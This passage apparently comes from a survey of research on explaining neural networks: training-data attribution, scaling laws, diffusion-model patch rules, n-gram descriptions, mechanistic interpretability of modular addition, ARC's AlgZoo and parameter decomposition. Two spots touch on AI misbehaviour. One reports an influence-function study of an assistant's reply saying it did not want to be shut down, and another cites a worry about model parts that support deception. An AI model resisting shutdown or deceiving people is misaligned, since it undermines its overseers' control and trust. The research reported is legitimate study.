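Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of the text sequences they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. No single sequence came close to determining an answer. An influence of 0.1 means adding another copy of a sequence would make the model's answer about 11% more probable, and larger influences were rare.

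The kind of training text that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. One test used an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were unrelated to its meaning. For the largest, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal doesn't want its crew to leave, and another top sequence described a man close to death in a desert. The order of the wording still mattered, because influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

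In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time for the 35-billion-parameter one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for finding a slope, and the same documents tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers.

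If a model has learned a procedure from many worked examples, its answer doesn't need to appear in any stored text. This helps explain why looking up similar contexts improved language models' knowledge more than their reasoning.

These findings are less secure than MAGIC's scores. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates only on models of up to 810 million parameters, and compared them with the local change that influence functions describe, not with the results of retraining. Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing influential documents from its fine-tuning data, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. One reason it gives is that a model's parameters can change without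 its behaviour changing.

The choice of method also affects which documents appear important. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Rankings of the training data differed widely between methods based on gradients, internal states, general-purpose text embeddings and shared words. Because each method measures similarity differently, a claim that a model relies on "similar" documents needs to be tested by retraining.

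### Another random seed, another answer

Training on the same data with another random seed can produce a different network, so removing an image might make the network less likely to answer "cat" in one training run and slightly more likely in another. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* found that this randomness changes even the true effect of removing an example. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence scores were inconsistent across random seeds that changed only the order of the data.

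Ilyas and Engstrom deal with this by fixing the seed and asking what would have happened to one particular model. This suits someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer. Someone choosing training data for a future model needs the average over many seeds, which MAGIC can supply only by repeating the whole analysis for each seed. Looking only at the average can also miss an example's effect on variation. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, identified examples that greatly change how much an output varies between runs without necessarily changing its average.

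KNN avoids the problem because storing data involves no chance, so each answer has one set of responsible examples.

### From a list of scores to an explanation

Even an accurate list of training examples could be too long to read, since 1% of 5 million sequences is 50,000. Image classifiers may be easier, since Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that each answer often depends on only a few training examples. For language models, a short description of what the top documents have in common may be more helpful than the list. From "documents that show how to calculate a slope", a reader can correctly infer that the model can handle new numbers, but not which calculation the network performs or when it will go wrong.

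Influence scores also can't be read as shares of an answer, as votes can in KNN. In the one-parameter model, the scores were 0.16 and −0.16, which sum to zero even though the slope is 1.2. Influences always sum to zero at the lowest point of the loss, because the examples' gradients cancel out there. The scores measure how the answer would change with different data, and the answer itself has to come from running the network.

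MAGIC therefore comes close to KNN in one respect, since it can predict fairly reliably what a particular network would have done without a small part of its training data. But it doesn't supply a rule that leads from the examples to the label, as KNN does. A complete list of influences for one input also doesn't give the answer for a slightly different input, whereas a list of neighbours in KNN often does. A reader has to run the network to get the new answer, and finding the examples behind it takes as much computation as several more training runs.

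## Can a short rule predict what a trained network will output?

A short rule can predict most of the detail in individual pictures from some small image generators, and applying it requires no training. Researchers have found nothing as good for language models. The short rules they do have predict averages, leave much of a mature model's behaviour unexplained, or fit well only when someone picks the rule after seeing the model's answer.

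### Laws about averages

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of neural networks is emerging that resembles mechanics in physics, and they call it "learning mechanics". It partly avoids Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparing networks with gases, because it concentrates on coarse statistics, such as the average loss over many examples. Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for it:

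1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including networks with many layers but no nonlinear functions.
2. Networks often become easier to analyse as their width or depth approaches infinity, which is how theorists came to distinguish lazy from rich training.
3. Simple formulas relate some of the averages that people measure during and after training.
4. Researchers can work out what many training settings do. With the right scaling, for example, they can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one.
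5. Very different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the formulas concerns how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction. When training uses all the data at every step, this curvature typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 200. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − 0.01c. At a curvature of 100, one step lands on the bottom. At 200 it lands equally far up the other side, and at 300 it lands twice as far away, so the swings keep growing. In real networks, these swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

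The best-known formulas are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For a network with N parameters:

loss = A × N^(−α)

As a made-up example, suppose α is 0.1 and a network with 100 million parameters has a loss of 3.0. Making the network ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. A network with a billion parameters would have a loss of about 2.38, and one with ten billion would have a loss of about 1.89. A company can use this calculation to estimate a large network's loss before paying to train it.

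But a scaling law doesn't predict any single answer. Suppose one model gives the correct word a probability of 80% on one question and 20% on another, while a second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.92, so a scaling law can't distinguish them, although they may well answer both questions differently. A scaling law therefore fails the first test applied earlier to k-nearest neighbours (KNN).

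Nobody can yet reliably calculate α for realistic networks without measuring it. For artificial languages, though, theorists can sometimes calculate a loss from the data alone. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does so for an early stage of training, when a transformer predicts each symbol from the two before it. The loss at that stage should be about ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2, where v is the number of symbols and f is the share of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar's rules use. With 1,000 symbols and f = 0.1, that loss is equivalent to guessing among about 187 equally likely symbols. The loss is an average, so it doesn't show which symbol the model will predict.

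### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics who think such a theory is impossible or pointless. Some sceptics complain that decades of work have failed to produce one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks became successful only recently, giving researchers many new regularities to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Other sceptics doubt that results about tiny models will ever extend to large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that extending them will take a long time, but point out that partial theories already help people choose training settings and trace outputs to training data.

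Some critics think that a model's behaviour is what matters and that a theory of parameters is too detailed to explain it. Simon and colleagues answer that people will need to study networks at several levels, just as physics, biology and psychology do with living things. Some people would prefer a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are necessary.

They also consider whether AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI is unlikely to develop the theory alone. They add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, which would be true even if AI made all the discoveries.

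These are good reasons to study averages, but answering Shen's question also requires rules that predict single outputs.

### Why a perfect image generator would copy its training data

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a network receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate the originals. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean image and moves slightly towards that estimate.

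Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. The best possible estimate, given the training images, is a weighted average of those images. Each image gets a weight proportional to

e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is its distance from the noisy picture and σ² is the variance of the noise. This resembles the vote in kNN-LM, since closer examples count for more.

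Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 4 and 6 from the noisy picture. When σ² is 1, the closer image gets 73% of the weight. When σ² falls to 0.1, it gets 99.995% at the same distances. In practice the picture also moves towards the closer image, which increases that image's weight further. The process therefore ends at a single training image, much like KNN with k = 1.

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models often produce pictures unlike any training image, so something must prevent them from learning the task perfectly.

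### Building new pictures from patches

Kamb and Ganguli identify two constraints in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first is locality, which means the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. The second is translation symmetry, which means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

They then worked out the best estimate a network could make under these constraints. With symmetry alone, it could produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, different parts of a picture could come from different training images, but each part would have to stay in its original position. With both, any part of the picture can come from any position in any training image. The resulting rule is:

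1. Start from a picture of pure noise.
2. For each pixel, compare the patch around it with every patch of the same size in the training images.
3. Weight each training patch by e^(−d²/2σ²), and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Average the central pixels of the training patches using these weights, and move the pixel slightly towards that average.
5. Reduce the noise level and repeat, using smaller patches as the noise falls.

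The full formula also shrinks the training images towards zero when noise is high, as the training process does. Near an edge of the picture, it uses only training patches in the same position relative to that edge.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if this process settles, every pixel in the finished picture has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch closest to its surroundings. The finished picture therefore agrees with KNN (k = 1) at every pixel. Many different pictures can meet this condition, and the starting noise determines which one appears.

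The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. Each pixel in a finished picture must match the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide are possible because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the central pixel's colour. A lone white pixel on a black background is impossible because the other eight pixels in its patch are black. Two training images can therefore produce a huge number of new pictures, and anyone can check whether a given picture is one of them.

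### How well does the patch rule match real networks?

To test the rule, Kamb and Ganguli started it and trained networks from the same noise and compared the finished pictures. The networks had two common convolutional designs, ResNet and UNet. The table gives the median r², which measures how closely the pictures agree, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
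| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the best model on two of these datasets, 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for clothing. The UNet's figure for faces comes from the version of the rule without translation symmetry, which fitted better. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most of the photographs, and this UNet could use information from the whole image, including each pixel's position.

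The rule also explains why the networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms. Given the same noise, it produced the same errors. In the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can start to become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

The fit is worse for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another directly. On 100 pictures from a UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the rule's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect formula that copies training images. Most often, the network's picture contained a recognisable object that seemed to have been formed from the rule's less coherent patchwork. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* gives a more general reason to expect such failures by showing that image generation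 can pass through a narrow transition in which no purely local method works.

For small convolutional networks, the patch rule is almost as informative as the description of KNN. It predicts individual outputs, builds them from pieces of real images, and can be rerun by anyone without some of the training images. But the comparisons above didn't test whether it correctly predicts the effect of removing images. One part of the rule, its patch sizes, also depends on the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli measured how large an area around each pixel each network used at each noise level, and set the patch sizes to match.

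The rule is much harder to apply than KNN. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 1,024 pixels each, which gives about 51 million patches. Each step compares the surroundings of every pixel with all of these patches, which takes about 52 billion comparisons, and then changes the surroundings that the next step has to compare. A person can't foresee the picture from the noise, but can expect that some pictures will have extra legs, and can check a finished picture by looking up the nearest patches.

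### Does locality come from the network or the data?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute that convolution makes image diffusion models local. They measured how strongly each input pixel affected the central pixel of the output. A UNet, a transformer and even a simple linear model gave almost identical patterns when trained on the same data, although only the UNet is built around convolution.

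The pattern of influential pixels changed with the data. The pixels formed a compact patch for ordinary photographs and the shape of a face for carefully aligned portraits. When Lukoianov and colleagues added a W-shaped correlation between pixels to a set of images, a W appeared in the trained model's pattern.

A theorem in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on training robots, is further evidence that the data matters. It applies to idealised data in which broad variations are much stronger than fine ones, as in many natural images. It shows that when there is little noise, the best possible estimate of each value depends almost entirely on nearby values. The theorem doesn't assume any kind of network.

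But the network's design must matter in some cases. In any one step, the ResNet that Kamb and Ganguli used could base each pixel of a 32 by 32 image on at most the 17 by 17 pixels around it, whatever the training data. The all-black and all-white images would make a good test, because their uniform colour gives no reason to ignore distant pixels. If data alone determined locality, every network trained on them would produce only plain black or plain white pictures, but a network limited to small patches should produce mosaics.

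The patch rule would be more useful as a description if locality comes mostly from the data, because people could then calculate the right patches from the training images without measuring a trained network. Lukoianov and colleagues built a formula this way and report that it matches a trained UNet better than earlier formulas did.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also imitates trained networks by combining estimates from local patches. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a similar rule for networks that restore damaged images. As the noise approaches zero, the rule sets each restored pixel to the centre pixel of the best-matching training patch. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) treats several of these theories as versions of a single two-step method that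 first summarises the relevant part of the noisy image and then predicts the clean patch from that summary.

### Predicting the next word from counts

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen tried to match a transformer language model's predictions using counts of N-grams (sequences of N tokens) from its training text. Each of Nguyen's rules takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token.

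Suppose the text so far is "the tired dog". One rule keeps all three words and counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". In each case:

probability of a word = times it followed the pattern ÷ times the pattern occurred

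Each rule is therefore much like k-nearest neighbors (KNN) with an all-or-nothing measure of similarity. Every matching passage counts as one vote for the word that followed it, and a reader can look up those passages.

There are 378 rules of this kind. Nguyen compared them with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. For each of the transformer's predictions, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest. The table shows how often that rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same word on 100 new stories.

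| Rules available | When was the rule chosen? | Same top word |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | After seeing the transformer's prediction | 78.0% |
| Keep or drop | After seeing the transformer's prediction | 71.1% |
| Keep only the last few tokens | After seeing the transformer's prediction | 65.6% |
| Keep the longest recent sequence found in the training data | In advance | 56.7% |

A different measure of closeness raised the best result to 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the best rules matched 68% of the time.

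Choosing the rule afterwards makes these results much less impressive. If ten people guess independently and each is right 20% of the time, at least one will be right 89% of the time. Picking the best guess after learning the answer therefore makes the guesser look much more accurate than they are. The effect is smaller here because Nguyen's rules overlap, but it is still substantial. In the last two rows of the table, which use the same kind of rule, choosing it in advance lowers the match by about nine percentage points.

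The transformer's top word matched the actual next word in the story 69.6% of the time. The actual next word would therefore predict the transformer's top word better than the rule chosen in advance.

Nguyen acknowledges the problem and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't show why or when a particular rule will apply. When five models trained on the same data in different orders agreed on a prediction, some rule usually came close to it. Agreement between models is therefore a sign that some rule will fit, but it doesn't identify which one. KNN doesn't have this problem, because its description includes how to choose the neighbours.

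### Choosing the formula before seeing the answer

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid picking a new rule for every word. They predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word by adding up three things:

- how common the word is;
- how often it followed the four words before it in a large collection of text;
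- how similar its meaning is to the meanings of the earlier words.

Each model at each stage of training had its own fitted set of weights for these three quantities, and the same weights applied to every word. The fits covered more than 1,400 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer designs. The formula worked almost as well on words left out of the fitting.

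Early in training, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. The figure then fell, though it stayed above 50% even for the largest models. Explaining half the variation still leaves a typical error 71% as large as the error from always guessing the average. The fit fell most for the largest models, as they began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests.

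It also does less than KNN, even when it fits well. It estimates the probability that a model assigns to a word someone supplies, and Michaelov and colleagues didn't test whether it could identify the word to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Another approach is to take the rules from the network's parameters. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) finds rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English", which links two words in a text to a likely next word. Because the rules come from the parameters, nobody has to choose them to fit a particular answer. The rules only partly describe transformers that also have layers without attention.

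Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, go further and calculate the parameters from the training text. They study transformers that have attention layers only and start with very small random parameters. Early in training, the table that links the current word to possible next words is approximately the learning rate times the number of steps times a table of counts. The entry in that table for word i followed by word j is:

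frequency of the pair "i j" − (frequency of i ÷ number of words in the vocabulary)

If "of the" makes up 0.5% of all pairs, "of" makes up 2% of all words, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the entry is almost exactly 0.005. The other parameters depend on two more kinds of statistics. One measures which words can replace each other, such as "car" and "truck", and the other measures which words tend to appear earlier in the same passage, such as a country before its capital.

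This is a prediction because anyone can do the counting before training starts. But the guarantee covers only early training. For a three-layer model that reads passages of 1,024 tokens and has a learning rate of 0.001, that means the first 19 steps, whereas Michaelov and colleagues trained even their own small models for 4,000. Im and colleagues report that the formulas continue to match the parameters beyond this early stage, although the proof no longer applies.

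## Can the algorithm inside a trained network be written down briefly?

The algorithm inside some trained networks can be written down briefly. Researchers have reduced one network with more than 200,000 parameters to a few lines of trigonometry that account for nearly everything it does. However, no one has yet fully explained another network that has only 432 parameters. For a small language model, the most detailed description so far is a list of about 10,000 parts, of which roughly 200 matter at any one point in a text.

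### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from zero after 112. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computations, with the aim of reverse-engineering them. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right. Nanda and colleagues concluded from its weights that it works like this:

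1. Place the two numbers on a circle, at angles A and B, and record the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of A + B:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. Give each possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches A + B.
4. Do the same on several circles, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

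For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These values match 1 o'clock, which gets a score of 1. 12 o'clock and 2 o'clock each get 0.866, and 7 o'clock gets −1.

With 113 hours, one circle isn't enough in practice, because an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places around the first circle instead of one, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. If the five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that was off by one would score −1.97.

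The evidence for this account is strong. The table that turns each number into the network's internal representation could contain waves of 56 frequencies, but only six had any real strength, and the later layers used five of them. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, its loss on new sums fell by about 80%. The best evidence comes from removing frequencies from the scores, because this shows that the network relies on the waves rather than merely containing them. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

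This network's output is nearly always the correct sum, so it can usually be predicted without trigonometry. The description becomes useful when someone alters the network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) cut one similar network down to a single circle, and its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers, as their formula for that network predicted.

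### How complete is the account?

Researchers still disagree about step 2. Zhong and colleagues first distinguished clock networks, which multiply at this step, from pizza networks, which average. In one network with fixed attention, they isolated each circle and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

When Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to all the scores of another network of this kind, the clock formula did better than the pizza formula, at 98% against 86%. They traced this to a weaker wave in most units, with twice the frequency of the main one. The weaker wave favours the correct answer in exactly the cases where averaging fails. Someone who knew only the pizza algorithm would therefore expect mistakes that the network doesn't make.

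McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every group. They found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock.

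In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the units formed almost the same flat disc in both. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, but the clock algorithm would produce a ring. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

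Another open question was how hundreds of inexact units together produce a reliable answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks of 512 units that add numbers on a 23-hour clock. Each unit settled on one frequency, and units with the same frequency had waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so their errors largely cancelled. They also proved, for a simplified network, that the random starting parameters determine which frequency each unit adopts. A unit adopts the frequency that starts out strong and well aligned between the unit's input and output.

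None of these papers disputes the circles, the frequencies or the way the scores add up, so the short description has survived. But the detailed account of how the network carries it out has changed several times, even though this is one of the most closely studied tasks in the field.

### Tiny networks that find the second-largest number

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, published it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely.

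ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a set of hidden units after each. Each unit's new value is a weighted sum of all the units' old values and the latest number, with negative sums replaced by zero. After the last number, the network scores every position and picks the one with the highest score.

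| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version ARC built by hand | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Only in part |

In a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network for this case has two hidden units, and all ten of its parameters are 1 or −1. After the network processes both numbers, one unit holds the second number minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. For the sequence 3, 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the scores for the two positions are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

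The trained network is less tidy. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form a × first number − b × second number, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, a and b must be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. From that mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

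### Counting the surprises

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation like this is complete. The method adds the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy, given the explanation, to the surprise of every check the explanation relies on. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, like a coin flip. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, like correctly guessing 11 coin flips in a row.

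| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four parameters linking the hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
| The close match between a and b in two regions | 22 |
| The accuracy itself, given all of the above | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible parameters. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard, because training probably had to make a and b match closely, but it did not separately calculate the number of bits that went into training.

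Like compact proofs, the method penalises explanations that just check every case, because each check adds to the total. ARC's explanation of the smallest network goes region by region, which is acceptable because there are only six. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

ARC shortened its analysis of the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several similar cases. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as good as one from running the network on random sequences with the same amount of computation. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

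### Where 432 parameters become too many

The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units, and ARC has worked out approximately what five of them do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. If the sequence starts 3, 7, 5, the first unit holds 0, then 3, then 7, and the second holds 3, then 4, then 0.

The other three units compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of these maximums leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number helps because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC's hand-built version applies this idea to all ten positions, but it needs 22 hidden units.

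The trained network has only 16 units, and most of the 11 unexplained ones have many connections to the others. ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in its own version. The descriptions of the five explained units are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the units get more complicated. ARC therefore has no way to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure that competes with running it on random sequences, and it has set this as an open challenge.

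The network isn't especially hard to understand by Lipton's standard of simulatability, because a patient person could work out one answer by hand with fewer than 3,000 multiplications. Guessing that it will pick the second-largest number is also right 95.3% of the time. Nobody can yet briefly explain why it fails on the other 4.7% of sequences and not on more of them.

A small number of parameters is therefore not sufficient for understanding. It isn't necessary either, since we can understand k-nearest neighbours (KNN) even when it stores a billion points, and the adding network even though it has more than 200,000 parameters. We understand KNN in the sense that a reader with the data can work out particular answers and how they would change. ARC's standard is harder to meet, because it wants to derive a network's accuracy from its structure. Even someone who understands KNN usually can't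 say how accurate it will be on new photographs without testing it.

### Splitting a network into simple parts

Analysing every unit by hand won't work for a language model, so researchers have tried to automate the search for short descriptions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits a network's parameters into components that meet three conditions:

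- Together they add up to the original parameters.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each of them is as simple as possible.

Suppose a network takes two inputs and returns twice the first and three times the second. Its parameters form a table with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method should split this into one table with only the 2 and another with only the 3. If the second input is zero, only the first table affects the output.

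The last condition rules out treating the entire network as a single component. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's inventors, explained to Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that this solution would add up correctly and need only one component for every input, but nobody would learn anything from it. The method measures simplicity by rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a table of parameters acts. Sharkey was undecided on whether a network has one true decomposition or people just prefer the shortest and simplest description that works.

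Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose correct parts they already knew, including one that computed more functions than it had units. The method found the correct parts with small errors. But *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. That paper replaced it with a version that needs less computation and used the new version on slightly larger networks.

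In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of those parameters, leaving out the tables that convert between words and internal states. This produced 9,972 active components, of which 205 on average mattered for each token. Many responded to recognisable kinds of text, and some worked together to detect phrases such as "it is". By editing one component by hand, they changed which emoticons the model predicted.

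The components lose some of the model's ability. With all of them switched on, the loss was 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only those marked as important for each token switched on, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

A harder test is to remove components marked as unimportant. If they really are unimportant, removing any combination of them should change very little. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination and measured how far the model's predictions moved, with zero meaning no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, but 40 after 320 steps, which means the predictions were wrecked. They think their decomposition should survive more of these attacks than it does, but that a decomposition doesn't have to survive them all, because rare combinations can do damage through tiny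 effects that never matter in normal use.

The full description isn't short. Each component consists of two lists that together contain 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 components contain 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the parameters they describe. But a reader has to look at only a small part of the description for any one token. This resembles k-nearest neighbors (KNN), where only a few of the stored points matter for each answer, except that a reader can usually understand a stored point without further work.

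Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the parameters in use isn't a short account of what they compute. Their diagrams show which components influence one another, but they don't fully explain what happens when components interact inside the network's nonlinear units. They also say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also worried that the method looks for parts that matter on few tokens, while the parts that matter most for safety, such as any that support deception, might be active on many.

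### How many features should a description use?

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break down another network's internal states instead of its parameters. They learn to express each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train them to reproduce the states accurately with as few features as possible.

Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that counting features rewards enormous dictionaries. Picking one feature from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one from a million takes about 20. Naming five features from the small dictionary therefore takes about 50 bits, while naming three from the large one takes about 60, so the small dictionary needs fewer bits even though it uses more features. The full description must also include how strongly each feature is active.

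In a test on images of handwritten digits, a dictionary of memorised digits needed very few features per image, and in the extreme case it worked like KNN with k = 1. A dictionary of tiny fragments was small, but each image needed many of them. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features were line segments like those a person might use to describe a digit.

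This result is encouraging, but the images are far simpler than a language model's internal states. Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that people can understand each feature separately, because a compressed file can be short and still unreadable. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that a short description may still pick out features that don't affect what the network does.

### A short algorithm and a long list of facts?

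A large network might consist of a short general algorithm and a store of facts that has to be long. People could still understand the network in much the same way as they understand KNN if they could find and read the facts behind each answer.

The adding network is good evidence that memorised answers and a general method can coexist in the same weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the network only memorised for about the first 1,400 passes through its training data. They could tell because removing the five key frequencies from its scores did not harm its performance on the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them did more and more harm, so the network increasingly relied on the general method, although it still did badly on new sums.

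The network's performance on new sums improved suddenly only after that, as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Before it happened, Nanda and colleagues could separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the memorised answers by keeping only the five frequencies, or by removing only those five.

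He et al. describe the same process as more entangled. In their account, the network memorises through a distorted version of the competition between frequencies that later produces the general method. Weight decay then removes the noise and sharpens the waves. The memorised answers and the general method therefore develop in the same units, so there is no separate group of units that stores the memorised answers and could be removed.

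These findings are compatible because two waves can pass through the same units and still be easy to separate by frequency, as a radio separates two stations broadcasting in the same area. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep only because they had already worked out the algorithm. Nobody has a comparable formula for the general part of a language model.

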